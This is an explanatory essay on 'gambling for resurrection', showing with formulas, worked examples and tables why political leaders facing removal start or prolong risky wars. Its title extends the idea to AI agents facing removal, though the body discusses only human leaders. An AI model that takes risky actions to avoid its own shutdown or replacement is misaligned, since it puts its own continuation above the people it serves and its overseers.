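# Gambling for resurrection by leaders, AI agents and developers who face removal

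## Why someone about to be removed may take a bad bet

Gambling for resurrection means taking a long-shot risk because success would prevent one's removal and failure would add little to what one already expects to lose. The bet can be sensible for the person who places it even when it is very bad for everyone that person serves. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some leaders start wars they will probably lose, and why others refuse to end wars they are already losing. Economists use the phrase for failing banks that put their depositors' remaining money into risky loans.

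### War as a failed bargain

War is hard to explain if leaders act sensibly. Fighting kills people and destroys wealth, so two states that end a war with some division of land or money would both have been better off agreeing on that division at the start.

In Fearon's (1995) example from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, two players have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each of them, so every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than a fight. The argument assumes that the stakes are divisible, that the players know there is one true chance of victory (whatever their own estimates of it), and that neither likes risk for its own sake. They may be neutral about risk or risk-averse, which means preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with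 the same average result. Fearon's main explanations for why rational states might still fail to find a deal are private information and commitment problems. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them. A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Fearon also considered stakes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but found them less convincing as a cause of war. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that these are really commitment problems too, because rivals for a throne could draw lots instead of fighting, but nothing would hold the loser to the result.

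All of this treats a state as one person who both decides to go to war and suffers the consequences. Fearon acknowledged this simplification in a footnote. War may be rational for leaders who enjoy its benefits while the population suffers the harm, and he thought such cases were very important in practice, but he left them out of his analysis. Gambling for resurrection is one such case. It is a principal-agent problem, in which an agent makes a decision on behalf of a principal but may have other interests. Here the leader is the agent, and the principal is the country, or whichever part of it can keep or dismiss a leader. The rule those people use to decide whether to keep the leader is called the retention rule.

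A small change to Fearon's example shows how a retention rule can cause a war. Suppose one country's leader will keep office only by bringing home at least $75. Winning the fight would be enough, since $100 less the $20 cost leaves $80. An even split would not be enough, although it is worth $20 more to the country than a fight is on average. The leader therefore prefers an even chance of victory to any split that brings in less than $75. To prevent the war, the other country would have to accept $25 or less, but it can expect $30 from fighting. So the two countries fight, though an even split would be worth more to both. If the leader needed only $60, the other country would do better to give up that much and keep $40.

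Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* gives a general version of the problem. It defines a leader's "political bias" as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. A leader with a ratio of 1 weighs a war just as the country would, and two such leaders can always find a payment that averts war if treaties are binding. A leader with a ratio above 1 finds war more attractive than the country does. For example, two equally rich countries might have even chances of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of each country's wealth and let the winner seize a fifth of the loser's. If no payment is on offer, a leader will want that war only if the leader's ratio is above 2. When the bias on one or both sides is strong enough, sometimes no payment can prevent war.

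Jackson and Morelli find that citizens may gain from a somewhat biased leader, whose readiness to fight extracts payments from other states, as long as the bias is not strong enough to cause wars the citizens do not want. Bias can also make a leader more cautious than the country would like. A democratic leader who would lose office over a lost war, for example, may give too much weight to the losses. Fear of removal can evidently make a leader either timid or reckless, depending largely on how much the leader still has to lose.

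### The threshold probability

Let C be the value to the leader of not gambling, V the value of a gamble that succeeds, and F the value of a gamble that fails. If the gamble succeeds with probability p, it is worth pV + (1 − p)F on average. That is more than C whenever p is above

p* = (C − F) / (V − F)

This threshold probability is the lowest chance of success that makes the risky act worthwhile for the decision-maker. The numerator is what they would lose by failing, and the denominator is how much better success is than failure. As C falls towards F, the threshold approaches zero, so almost any chance of success is enough to make the act worthwhile for them.

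Suppose that a war has a 40% chance of victory, that victory adds 1,000 days to a leader's time in office, and that defeat takes away up to 1,000. A leader with 1,000 days left will end up with either 2,000 days or none. That averages 800, 200 fewer than without the war, so fighting would increase this leader's expected time in office only if the chance of victory were above 50% (1,000/2,000). A leader with 100 days left will end up with either 1,100 days or none. That averages 440, a gain of 340, and the threshold is only about 9% (100/1,100). At a 40% chance of victory, fighting increases expected time in office for any leader with fewer than about 667 days left.

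In the example, defeat takes 1,000 days in office from the secure leader, but at most the remaining 100 from the insecure one. This is truncated punishment, a limit on how much worse off failure can make the decision-maker, however much it harms others. The insecure leader's threshold would return to 50% only if failure were as bad for them as losing 1,000 days. Since they have only 100 days to lose, the difference would have to come from something worse than loss of office, such as prison or death. Some political scientists, however, think that fear of those punishments is what drives leaders to gamble.

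The country's threshold stays the same when the leader's falls. In Fearon's example, a country that could have an even split has C = $50, V = $80 and F = −$20, so it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 70%. The leader who needs $75 to survive would lose office either by accepting the split or by losing the war. If this leader cares only about office, C equals F and the leader's threshold is zero. When the chance of winning is between zero and 70%, the leader would choose war and the country would choose the even split.

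The formula also fits timid leaders. If a leader can count on 1,000 more days in office without a war, victory would add only 100, and defeat would remove the leader at once, then the leader gains from fighting only when the chance of winning is above 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. Such a leader will turn down wars that the country may have good reason to fight.

Being near the end is not enough to make a gambler, because success has to be able to prevent the removal. Regular removal is loss of office by the established procedure, such as an election, a term limit or a resignation. Forcible removal is loss of office through force or the threat of it, such as a coup, a revolt or a foreign invasion. Victory in a war might win an election or discourage plotters. It does nothing for the tenure of a president in the last months of a final term. For that president V is no higher than C, the threshold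 is 100%, and the gamble has no point. (A president who cares about reputation may see it differently.)

The formula also takes the odds as given, so a leader can gamble for resurrection while knowing that defeat is more likely than victory. Leaders who overrate their army may also start hopeless wars, but they do so by mistake.

### Starting a war, prolonging it, or fighting it more riskily

Writers use "gambling for resurrection" to describe three different decisions, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

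For a leader at peace who is considering starting a war, C is whatever the leader would get from staying at peace. The gamble is worth taking only if the leader is already in serious trouble for some other reason, such as a failing economy or a restless army, and victory abroad could fix it. Many troubled leaders have no suitable enemy, or have problems that no victory would fix.

The conditions for prolonging a losing war are easier to meet, because the war itself has put the leader in danger. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, describe a leader who continues "an unsuccessful war that a well-informed principal would terminate" because stopping would mean removal. For this leader, peace on losing terms is nearly as bad as total defeat, so C has already dropped close to F. Prorok (2013) applies the same reasoning to civil wars but limits it to culpable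 leaders, those whom others can hold responsible for the war. A leader who inherited the war can more easily escape blame for losing it, and so has less reason to fight on.

In a prolonged war, unlike a new one, a leader may fight on only to delay removal. If the leader will fall when the war ends, each further month of fighting is another month in office, even with no hope of victory. From the outside this looks just like gambling on victory, and the length of the war alone is not enough to distinguish the two motives.

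The remaining decision is how to fight. Goemans and Fey (2008) point out in *Risky but Rational* that leaders can deliberately make a war's outcome more uncertain. They can move troops from one front to attempt a breakthrough on another, which leaves the first front easier for the enemy to break through. Or they can try something new, as Germany did in 1917 when it let its submarines sink ships without restriction, knowing this would probably bring the United States into the war.

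Fearon doubted that many leaders like risk, and compared one who did to a compulsive gambler who would keep betting until the state was gone. Goemans and Fey reply that a leader with no special taste for risk can still seek it in some circumstances and avoid it in others. In their model, a leader cares only about staying in office, and does so with the backing of more than half of the selectorate, the people whose support the leader needs. Each member is more likely to back the leader if the war turns out better. The leader can accept the war's current expected outcome or choose a gamble with the same average outcome.

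Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and each of the 200 people in the selectorate supports the leader with a probability equal to the score. By Goemans and Fey's approximation, a leader who settles at 0.4 has about an 8% chance of keeping office. An even gamble between 0.3 and 0.5 is no better for the country on average, but it raises the leader's chance to about 25%, because 0.5 gives even odds of survival and 0.3 gives almost none. For a leader who could settle at 0.6, an even gamble between 0.5 and 0.7 lowers the chance from about 92% to about 75%. The retention rule, rather than temperament, would therefore lead the same person to gamble when losing and play safe when winning.

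Goemans and Fey also disagree with Downs and Rocke about why leaders gamble. Downs and Rocke attribute it to the leader knowing more about the war than the people who must judge it. In Goemans and Fey's model, no one has private information, but losing leaders still gamble because the selectorate cannot commit to sparing a leader who does badly. If Goemans and Fey are right, better information for the public would not remove the incentive to gamble.

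All three decisions differ from war as a distraction from troubles at home. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare define a diversionary incentive as the temptation to provoke a crisis abroad to rally support at home, and gambling for resurrection as a risky act by someone whose alternative is certain to be very bad. The slides illustrate the rally with George W. Bush, whose approval rating rose by 35 points after the attacks of September 11, 2001, before any victory. A leader who wants a distraction benefits from the conflict itself and would like it to do little damage and be hard to lose. In the formula, a rally improves both F and V. A leader who gambles for resurrection benefits only from success, and a small, safe quarrel would not be enough. Authors do not always use the two names this way. Goemans and Fey call theirs a model of diversionary war, although the leaders in it gain nothing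 from a conflict except through the way it ends.

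## The view that judging leaders by results makes losing leaders gamble

A country that wants to keep its leaders out of foolish wars can threaten to remove those whose wars go badly. The threat discourages leaders from starting a war, but it encourages a leader who is already losing one to gamble on fighting on, because only victory will now prevent removal. Downs and Rocke call this by-product of deterrence paradoxical.

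### What the public cannot see

In their account, the head of state knows far more than the public about how a foreign intervention is likely to go. The public also doesn't know whether the leader is more eager or more reluctant to fight than it would like. Goemans and Fey, summarising the model, describe such leaders as adventurous or timid. An adventurous leader goes to war when a well-informed public would stay out, and a timid one stays out when such a public would want to go in. The public would like to deter both mistakes.

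People judging a leader who went to war would ideally ask whether the war was a good bet at the time. But they never saw the odds, so they have to go by how the war turned out. This is weak evidence, since a war with a 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten. Leaders still gain and lose power because of it. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) contrasts two prime ministers. Anthony Eden resigned after Britain's failure at Suez in 1956. Menachem Begin ordered a successful air strike on an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before Israel's 1981 election, in which his party finished about 10,000 votes ahead of its nearest rival.

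An invented example, much simpler than Downs and Rocke's model, shows what a retention rule can do under these conditions. Suppose that leaders care only about office, and always keep it after a victory and lose it after a defeat. They will then go to war whenever the chance of victory is higher than their chance of keeping office if they stay out. If a war is in the country's interest only when the chance of victory is above 70%, the public should keep 70% of the leaders who stay out. If it kept all of them, leaders would fight only when certain of winning. If it kept only 40%, they would fight wars at even odds.

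The right figure also depends on the leader. A leader who enjoys war enough to give up a tenth of the value of office for it would need an 80% chance of staying on after keeping the peace, while one who dislikes war just as much would need 60%. A public that cannot tell the two apart has to pick one figure, and will get some wars it does not want or miss some that it wants.

Even the right figure removes some leaders who decided well. At 70%, three in ten of those who correctly stayed out lose their jobs, and so does anyone who fights at 90% odds and loses. Downs and Rocke consider this bad for both sides, because the public may throw out an effective leader and a well-meaning leader may fall after making the best possible decision in a difficult case. In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), they argue more broadly that uncertainty at home affects international politics less through the misjudgments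 it causes than through the rules people adopt because they know misjudgments are possible. They give gambling for resurrection as one example.

### The losing leader's choice

In another invented example, a war has already gone wrong. If the leader settles today, the country loses 10 and the leader loses office. If the leader fights on, there is a 20% chance that the country recovers everything and the leader stays in office, and an 80% chance that the country's loss grows to 30 and the leader loses office anyway.

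Fighting on gives the country an average loss of 24, compared with 10 for settling. The leader fights on anyway, because doing so offers a 20% chance of staying in office and settling offers none. The leader would fight on at any chance of recovery above zero, while a public with the same information would do so only if the chance were above two-thirds, the point at which the average loss from fighting on drops to 10.

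The obvious remedy is for the public to keep at least 20% of the leaders who settle, so that a leader in this position gains nothing by fighting on.

Leniency that gives a leader exactly a 20% chance of staying in power after a failed war does not make starting a war more attractive, because the leader already had that chance by gambling. The public is offering the same chance with less harm to the country, but it does not know that the figure is 20%.

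Suppose that half of all failing wars have a 20% chance of recovery and the other half have a 60% chance, and that only the leader knows which kind of war it is. Both chances are below two-thirds, so the country would want to end both kinds of war. To get leaders to settle in either case, the public has to keep 60% of those who settle in office, even though keeping 20% would have been enough for the half whose wars had only a 20% chance of recovery.

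This affects the decision to start a war. Suppose a leader who is secure at peace is considering a war with a 40% chance of quick victory, worth 5 to the country, and a 60% chance of ending up in the losing position above. If the public removes everyone who settles, the leader's overall chance of staying in office is 64% (40% from quick victory, plus 60% of the average 40% chance of recovery). If the public keeps 60% of those who settle, it is 76%. Starting the war therefore lowers the leader's chance of staying in office by 36 percentage points under the harsh rule and 24 under the lenient one. A leader willing to accept a drop of up to 30 points will start the war only under the lenient rule.

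| | Remove everyone who settles | Keep 60% of those who settle |
|---|---|---|
| What a losing leader does | Fights on | Settles |
| Leader's chance of keeping office after starting the war | 64% | 76% |
| Country's average loss per war started | 8.8 | 4 |

The lenient rule more than halves the damage from each war but leads to more wars. With these numbers, the harsh rule is better for the country only if leniency would lead to more than 2.2 times as many wars. The theory doesn't determine that multiple, which depends on how many leaders are eager enough for war to need deterring and how often a failing war can still be rescued.

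Ashworth and Ramsay (2022) point out in *The Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* that Downs and Rocke did not fully work out the best possible rule. Ashworth and Ramsay solve a related problem in which a leader can leave matters as they are or start a crisis, which ends in either a settlement or a war. The leader has a private estimate of the chance of victory. The public sets a separate chance of the leader keeping office for each of the three outcomes.

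Under the best rule, a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down always does worse than one who never started it. Whether that leader should also do worse than one who goes to war depends on the costs of fighting. When these are low, the public does best to treat leaders who back down more kindly than those who fight, which offsets a leader's bias towards war. When they are high, the public does best to treat leaders who back down more harshly than those who fight. This strengthens a leader's bargaining position and always results in peace.

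So a public can treat leaders who settle more leniently than leaders who fight and still discourage them from starting a crisis. But the leaders in Ashworth and Ramsay's model have no reason to gamble for resurrection, because their chance of keeping office depends on the course they chose and not on who won. Such a rule works only if leaders also care how the crisis turns out for the country. Leaders who cared only about office would ignore the odds of winning and take whichever course was most likely to keep them in power. Ashworth and Ramsay also assume that the public will stick to its rule once the crisis is over.

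### Gambling with nothing hidden

Goemans and Fey reject that last assumption. Voters would gain from promising to keep leaders who are in a bad position, but nobody would believe the promise, because voters have no reason to keep a leader once the bad result has arrived.

This is more an assumption than a finding, because the voters in the model do not make choices and their support simply rises and falls with the outcome. One objection is that if everything is known, a bad result reveals nothing new about the leader, so voters have no clear reason to remove anyone. Supporters in Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model do have a reason, since they remove a leader when they expect a successor to give them more, even after allowing for what they would lose by making the change.

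The rest of Goemans and Fey's argument comes from counting supporters. Let n people each back the leader with probability s, independently of one another. On average ns of them will do so, and the leader needs n/2. The gap between the two is n(s − 1/2). Random variation in the number of supporters grows only with the square root of n, so Goemans and Fey divide the gap by √n and get

chance of survival ≈ Φ[√n(s − 1/2)]

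where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Plotted against s, this makes an S. The curve is almost flat when the leader has very little support or a great deal, and it is steepest at one-half, where a few people decide the matter.

The formula is approximate. The standard deviation of the number of supporters is √(ns(1 − s)), which is about half of √n when s is near one-half, so the true curve is steeper than the one the formula gives. The figures for 100 supporters are below.

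| Each supporter's chance of backing the leader | Survival by the formula | Exact chance of at least 50 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | under 1% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 98% | over 99% |

The S shape makes the even gamble between 0.3 and 0.5 worthwhile for a leader at 0.4. By the formula, moving up adds 34 percentage points to the leader's chance of survival and moving down subtracts only 14, so the gamble raises that chance from 16% to 26%. For a leader at 0.6, the matching gamble lowers it from 84% to 74%. Both effects are larger in the exact figures, where the gamble raises the losing leader's chance from 3% to 27% and lowers the winning leader's from 98% to 77%.

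A losing leader can do better than an even gamble. Goemans and Fey show that, among all gambles with the same average result, the leader's best one combines a result somewhat above the survival line with the worst result possible. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1 and support equals the score, the best gamble for the leader at 0.4 is roughly a 62% chance of 0.64 and a 38% chance of zero, which raises the chance of survival to about 57%. A leader who ends up at 0.3 is nearly certain to fall anyway, so ending up at zero is hardly worse, and accepting that risk allows better odds of the good result. This is an extreme form of truncated punishment. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that real leaders can seldom choose their odds so freely.

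They also suspect that a larger selectorate would make leaders more reckless when losing and more cautious when winning. The formula supports this. With 10,000 supporters, a leader at 0.4 has essentially no chance without a gamble and about a 25% chance with the even gamble. But the effect depends on supporters deciding independently. Real supporters see the same news and tend to move together, which would make the curve flatter in a large country than the formula implies.

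Valenzuela Correa and Smith reach a similar result without counting supporters. In their model, the verdict on a leader depends partly on luck, and a dispute abroad increases the role of luck. A leader who expects to fall one standard deviation short of what supporters demand has a 16% chance of survival. A dispute that is as unpredictable as everything else combined, and makes no difference on average, would raise that chance to 24%. For a leader who expects to exceed what supporters demand by one standard deviation, the same dispute would lower the chance from 84% to 76%. They therefore predict that democratic leaders avoid disputes unless they are already in serious danger of removal.

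Long-serving autocrats can survive bad results because their supporters stay loyal, expecting continued private rewards. Saddam Hussein, for example, lost the war over Kuwait and kept power. An autocrat that secure could lose a reckless war and remain in office, but starting one would not be a gamble for resurrection, because the autocrat does not need a victory to stay in power.

### Buying off the gambler

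If both sides can see that a losing leader is about to gamble, the winning side could offer better terms to prevent it. The offer has to give the losing leader at least as good a chance of survival as the gamble would. Whether the winning leader will make such an offer depends on how the concession would affect their own support at home.

In an invented example that uses Goemans and Fey's formulas, two countries are dividing a disputed territory, and each leader has 100 supporters. The losing country is on course to get 30% of the land. Each of the winning leader's supporters backs that leader with a probability equal to their country's final share. The losing leader's supporters are harder to please, and each backs their leader with a probability of only three-quarters of their country's final share.

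The losing leader's best gamble has about a 35% chance of winning 86% of the land and a 65% chance of losing all of it. It gives the leader a 32% chance of staying in office, compared with almost none from settling for 30% of the land. To match that chance, the winning leader would have to hand over about 61% of the land, twice what the loser is on course to get. The winning leader would then have only a 15% chance of staying in office, compared with 65% if the gamble goes ahead. So they make no deal, even though the winning leader dislikes risk and knows the loser will gamble. Goemans and Fey think a deal would have required this kind of concession from British leaders before Germany's submarine decision of 1917.

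A smaller offer can prevent the gamble when the loser's supporters are easier to please. If they back their leader with a probability of 1.25 times their share, for example, an offer of about 41% is enough. The winning leader makes the offer because it gives an 82% chance of survival, against 68% if the gamble goes ahead. Goemans and Fey prove that, when the selectorates are large enough, the dividing line between settling and gambling is where the two selectorates are equally demanding.

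Goemans and Fey's proof, however, depends on which side can make offers. Only one leader in their model can propose terms. If that leader is losing, the gamble always goes ahead, because the winner cannot offer a concession. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold if both sides can make offers, but they do not show it. If the winner could propose terms too, some of these gambles would probably become settlements, because the winner would sometimes find a concession worth making.

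### If removal is not the worst outcome

In both accounts, losing office is the worst that can happen to a leader. Goemans and Fey give keeping office a value of 1 and losing it a value of 0, whether the leader falls after a modest setback or after the country's total defeat. This is why their losing leader is so willing to risk total defeat. Goemans and Fey say this assumption could be improved, because leaders who fall after a total defeat may meet a much worse fate than those who fall after a moderate one, especially in authoritarian states.

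The difference could reverse the decision of the leader with a 20% chance of recovery. Suppose a leader who settles only loses office, while one who fights on and fails also goes to prison. If prison is more than a quarter as bad for the leader as losing office, the gamble is no longer worth taking. But if the leader would also go to prison after settling, fighting on is more attractive than it would be with no threat of prison, because it is the only way to both keep office and stay out of prison.

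## The view that leaders fear punishment after removal more than removal

Before he built the gambling model with Fey, Hein Goemans based a theory of war on what happens to leaders after different kinds of defeat. A central case was the First World War, which the leaders of Germany and Russia kept fighting after they realised they were losing. According to Goemans's *Which Way Out?* (2008), the fate they expected after losing office can explain why they went on for so long, but the risk of losing office cannot.

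### Moderate and disastrous defeats

Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, distinguishes three outcomes for a leader who loses a war. The leader may stay in power, lose power, or lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death. The outcome depends on the type of regime and on whether the defeat is moderate or disastrous. Roughly, a country loses some territory or money in a moderate defeat and is left at the victor's mercy in a disastrous one.

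A dictator can usually survive a moderate defeat, because anyone who complains about it risks arrest. A disastrous defeat may destroy the army and police that protect the dictator from enemies who want revenge for years of repression. A dictator who is losing therefore has good reason to stop fighting while the defeat is still moderate.

A democratic leader will probably lose office even after a moderate defeat. But the opposition can take power by winning an election, so it has little need to jail the leader. *War and Punishment* (Goemans, 2000), a book on the same theory, argues that democracies leave losing wars early to appease the public, and dictatorships do so to keep enemies at home from overthrowing them.

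In mixed regimes, which lie between democracy and dictatorship, several groups compete for power, but much of the population has no access to it. Such a regime represses part of the population but cannot silence all opposition, so even a moderate defeat in war may bring it down. The people who overthrow it have had no peaceful way to remove it, and are likely to punish its leaders. A disastrous defeat would bring the same punishment, so a leader who is already losing risks little by fighting on in the hope that the war will turn.

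The table below applies the threshold formula to these fates. In this made-up example, the leader values staying in power at 1,000, losing it without punishment at 0, and losing it with punishment at −1,000.

| Regime | After a moderate defeat | After a disastrous defeat | Threshold for fighting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | Stays in power | Loses power, with punishment | 100% |
| Democracy | Loses power | Loses power, perhaps with punishment | 50% with punishment, 0% without |
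| Mixed regime | Loses power, with punishment | Loses power, with punishment | 0% |

Democracies are the hardest case for the theory. If a democratic leader would lose office, and nothing more, after either a moderate or a disastrous defeat, the leader should gamble, as Downs and Rocke expect. Democratic leaders would settle early only if a disastrous defeat threatened them with something worse than removal, such as imprisonment by the victor, or if they cared about something besides office, such as their reputation or their party.

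For the leader of a mixed regime, the threshold is zero whether the punishment is exile or death, because it follows either kind of defeat. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans argues that fighting teaches each side how strong the other is, and that a war can end once both agree on how it would probably turn out. A side that learns it is weaker would normally lower its demands, but a leader who will be punished for anything short of victory has reason not to. Goemans therefore expects wars to last longer, and to kill more soldiers on both sides, when the losing side is a mixed regime.

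### How punishment changes the threshold

Punishment has a similar effect on a leader who is deciding whether to start a war. In the earlier example, a leader who has 100 days left in office and would gain 1,000 more by winning should fight if the chance of victory is above 9%. Suppose the leader also faces a prison sentence, which he or she considers as bad as losing 1,000 days in office.

If the leader goes to prison only after a defeat, the value of failure, F, falls from 0 to −1,000, and the threshold rises to about 52%. If the leader also goes to prison when the 100 days of peace run out, so that only victory prevents it, the value of not fighting, C, falls by 1,000 too. The threshold is then about 5%, lower than with no threat of prison.

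| Who goes to prison | Value of peace (C) | Value of victory (V) | Value of defeat (F) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 1,100 | 0 | 9% |
| Only a leader who loses the war | 100 | 1,100 | −1,000 | 52% |
| Any leader who does not win a war | −900 | 1,100 | −1,000 | 5% |

Most leaders cannot be sure what will happen to them if they stay at peace. Suppose a leader has a 40% chance of victory and would certainly go to prison after a defeat. The leader should then fight if the chance of prison after staying at peace is above 26%. Below that, the threat of prison after defeat deters the leader from fighting.

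### What happens to leaders after they lose office

The theory needs evidence that some leaders can expect punishment even if they have not lost a war. In *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans (2011) compared leaders removed by regular means with leaders removed by force, and recorded what had happened to them a year after they left office.

| How the leader lost office | Number of leaders | Safe a year later | Exile, prison or death |
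|---|---|---|---|
| Regular removal | 1,485 | 93% | 7% |
| Forcible removal | 489 | 20% | 80% |

Of the leaders who lost office by force, 40% went into exile, 23% went to prison and 17% died. Goemans found nearly the same percentages in an earlier version of the data, which covered 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. That version counted refuge in a foreign embassy as exile and house arrest as prison, and recorded only the worst punishment each leader suffered. It included only punishments within a year of leaving office, because a later one might be for something the leader did after that.

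These percentages include assassinations, which count as forcible removal, so for some of the leaders who died, the killing was itself the removal. But 76% of the leaders in this group who survived went into exile or to prison. Exile makes up half of the punishments, and a comfortable exile may be hardly worse than retirement. The one-year limit also leaves out slow prosecutions.

Goemans explains the difference by arguing that people who seize power by force have reason to stop their predecessor from returning the same way. Exile, prison or death makes it harder for a former leader to gather supporters. The winner of an election has less to fear from the loser, who would normally have to win another election to return.

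With these figures, two leaders who each have 100 days left in office can need very different chances of victory to justify fighting. Suppose that defeat always leads to forcible removal, with an 80% chance of a punishment worth 1,000 days, and that victory rules it out. A leader who already expects a coup has the same 80% chance of punishment at peace, and should fight if the chance of victory is above about 5%. A leader who expects to lose an election has only a 7% chance of punishment at peace, and should fight only if the chance of victory is above about 44%. If the chance is 40%, the first leader should fight and the second should not.

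Goemans gives several reasons why defeat makes a coup more likely, though it does not always lead to forcible removal. A lost war often leads to a reorganisation of the army, which can end the careers of officers who performed badly. The victor may also demand a smaller army. A coup could let officers block both changes, and Goemans points out that it may be a gamble for resurrection by officers trying to save their own careers.

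Defeat also makes it easier for plotters to act together. The worse the defeat, the more people will think the leader incompetent, and the more confident each can be that others will join a revolt. Goemans gives the example of Greece's King Constantine I, who lost the throne after a disastrous war with Turkey. Sometimes the victorious army removes the leader, though in Goemans's data foreign states directly deposed only 43 leaders. Because people who want to use force have reason to strike while the leader is weak, Goemans expects defeated leaders to lose office by force or not at all.

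### How fear of removal can cause or prevent war

Chiozza and Goemans describe two ways that fear of forcible removal can lead to war, which they call "fighting for survival" and "gambling for survival." They also argue that leaders who fear only regular removal will avoid war, which they call "peace through insecurity."

A leader is "fighting for survival" when the war itself weakens rivals at home. The leader can send disloyal officers to the front, where they are far from the capital and may die. Goemans compares this to the biblical story of King David, who sent Uriah the Hittite into the thick of battle to get rid of him. Fighting for survival works best for a leader who starts the war and can choose its time and place, whereas a rally around the flag should also help a leader whose country is attacked.

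Goemans's main example is Idi Amin, the military ruler of Uganda. In 1978 the economy was collapsing and the army, on which Amin depended, was restless. Amin began to purge his inner circle, especially General Mustafa Adrisi, his vice-president and the commander of the armed forces. After Adrisi had a highly suspicious car accident, his supporters in the army openly revolted. Amin's forces crushed the revolt, and the survivors fled into Tanzania. Amin sent soldiers across the border to pursue them, which started the war between the two countries.

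The invasion also gave Amin a chance to hide the killing of his own men. When Tanzania recaptured the border area he had occupied, its forces found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in a place where no Tanzanian troops had been. Tanzanian commanders concluded that these were mutineers whom Amin's side had executed and left there to look like battle casualties. Amin may also have hoped that plunder would keep other soldiers loyal for a while.

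Some of this evidence comes from Amin's enemies. Milton Obote, who called the invasion "a desperate measure", was living in exile in Tanzania after Amin had overthrown him as president. But Amin's own explanation was similar. He described the invasion as a precaution to stop exiles from infiltrating Uganda. He lost the war, and in 1979 Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles drove him from power. He spent the rest of his life in exile.

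Fighting for survival, unlike gambling for resurrection, can make sense for a leader who has no chance of victory. Suppose the leader who expects a coup can use the war to get rid of some of the plotters, which lowers the chance of punishment after defeat from 80% to 60%. Defeat is then worth −600 and peace −700, so this leader would gain from starting a war even if defeat were certain.

Gambling for survival is gambling for resurrection with the leader's life or liberty at stake as well as office, and it depends on victory. A victorious army has more prestige, so it can get much of what it wants from the government without a coup. Ambitious generals can use their popularity to seek power by ordinary means. Plotters also find it harder to persuade troops to overthrow a leader who has just won a war, and a coup becomes riskier because each plotter expects fewer others to join. Defeat has the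 opposite effects, but a leader who already expects a coup has little more to lose.

Peace through insecurity applies to leaders who are likely to lose office in the regular way. Victory may do little to save them, because voters also care about other things. Winston Churchill lost office after victory in the Second World War, as did Bülent Ecevit after Turkey's 1974 war in Cyprus and George H. W. Bush after the Gulf War. According to Goemans, voters in all three cases cared more about what they saw as the leader's economic incompetence. Defeat, however, could lead to a coup against a leader who was heading for a safe retirement. If victory adds only 200 days to the tenure of the leader who expects to lose an election, the threshold rises from 44% to about 75%.

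Valenzuela Correa and Smith expect serious danger of removal to make democratic leaders more willing to enter disputes, whereas Chiozza and Goemans expect the danger of regular removal to make leaders less willing. Who is right depends largely on how many votes a victory can win. Begin's pre-election air strike fits the first view. Churchill's election defeat fits the second, but it shows only that victory may not be enough, because he did not fight the war to win an election.

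### Why a frightened leader may not resign

A leader who fears a coup can resign before it happens instead of going to war. Resignation counts as regular removal, and 93% of leaders removed by regular means were safe a year later.

That figure is weak evidence of what would happen to a leader like Amin if he resigned, because many of the 1,485 leaders lost elections or reached term limits in countries where former leaders are usually safe. A leader with violent enemies would need a promise of safety from whoever took over, and the successor may have no reason to keep it. Resigning gives the successor the soldiers, police and money that the leader could have used to resist, and the successor can then prevent a comeback by imprisoning the former leader.

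The leader and the rival might both prefer a safe resignation to the alternatives. The rival would gain power without the risk of a failed coup, and the leader would stay alive and free. But a leader who expects the rival to break a promise of safety will not resign. This is a commitment problem, like the one between leaders and their supporters in Goemans and Fey's model.

Even a successor who sincerely promises not to punish the former leader may be unable to protect them. The successor could lose power to someone who never made the promise, or face pressure from people who want revenge. A leader who has treated opponents brutally is probably in the most danger. A foreign government can sometimes solve the problem by offering exile, but the leader then has to trust that government and its successors.

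The commitment problem explains why some leaders who would like to resign do not, but this doesn't mean that most threatened leaders are in that position. Some can secure a safe retirement, and those who do would appear among the regular removals. Others may refuse to resign because they want to keep power. To distinguish fear of punishment from desire for power, one would need to know what the leader expected to happen after resigning.

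### How much a leader will concede to avoid war

Fear of removal can also make it harder for two countries to reach a deal. Debs and Goemans (2010) argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders are more willing to make concessions when the outcome of a dispute has less effect on their tenure and when losing office would harm them less.

Fearon's example, in which two players divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it, can show why. Suppose each player is a leader who values the country's money as much as their own. If office is not at stake, a leader will accept any deal worth more than $30.

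Now suppose that each dollar of the $100 that the leader wins, by a deal or by fighting, adds one percentage point to the leader's chance of staying in office. Supporters ignore the cost of fighting. If staying in office is worth $100 more to the leader than losing it, fighting is worth $80 on average: $50 from the stakes, minus the $20 cost, plus $50 for a 50% chance of staying in office. A $40 deal is also worth $80, because the 40% chance of staying in office that comes with it is worth another $40, so the leader will reject anything less. If losing office also means prison, and staying in office is worth $400 more than losing it, the minimum rises to $46.

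A concession now makes the leader less safe as well as poorer, while avoiding a war still saves only $20. The table shows the smallest deal the leader will accept, depending on how strongly each dollar affects their chance of staying in office.

| Effect of each dollar on the chance of staying in office | Losing office is safe ($100 at stake) | Losing office means prison ($400 at stake) |
|---|---|---|
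| A quarter of a percentage point | $34 | $40 |
| One percentage point | $40 | $46 |

Two leaders who would each accept $34 can agree on any split that gives each of them between $34 and $66. Two who each need $46 can agree only on splits that give each between $46 and $54. Fear of removal therefore does not cause a war by itself in this example, but it leaves less room for mistakes. If each leader wrongly believed their own side had a 55% chance of winning, the first two would each need only $39 and could still agree. The other two would each need at least $51, so no deal could satisfy both.

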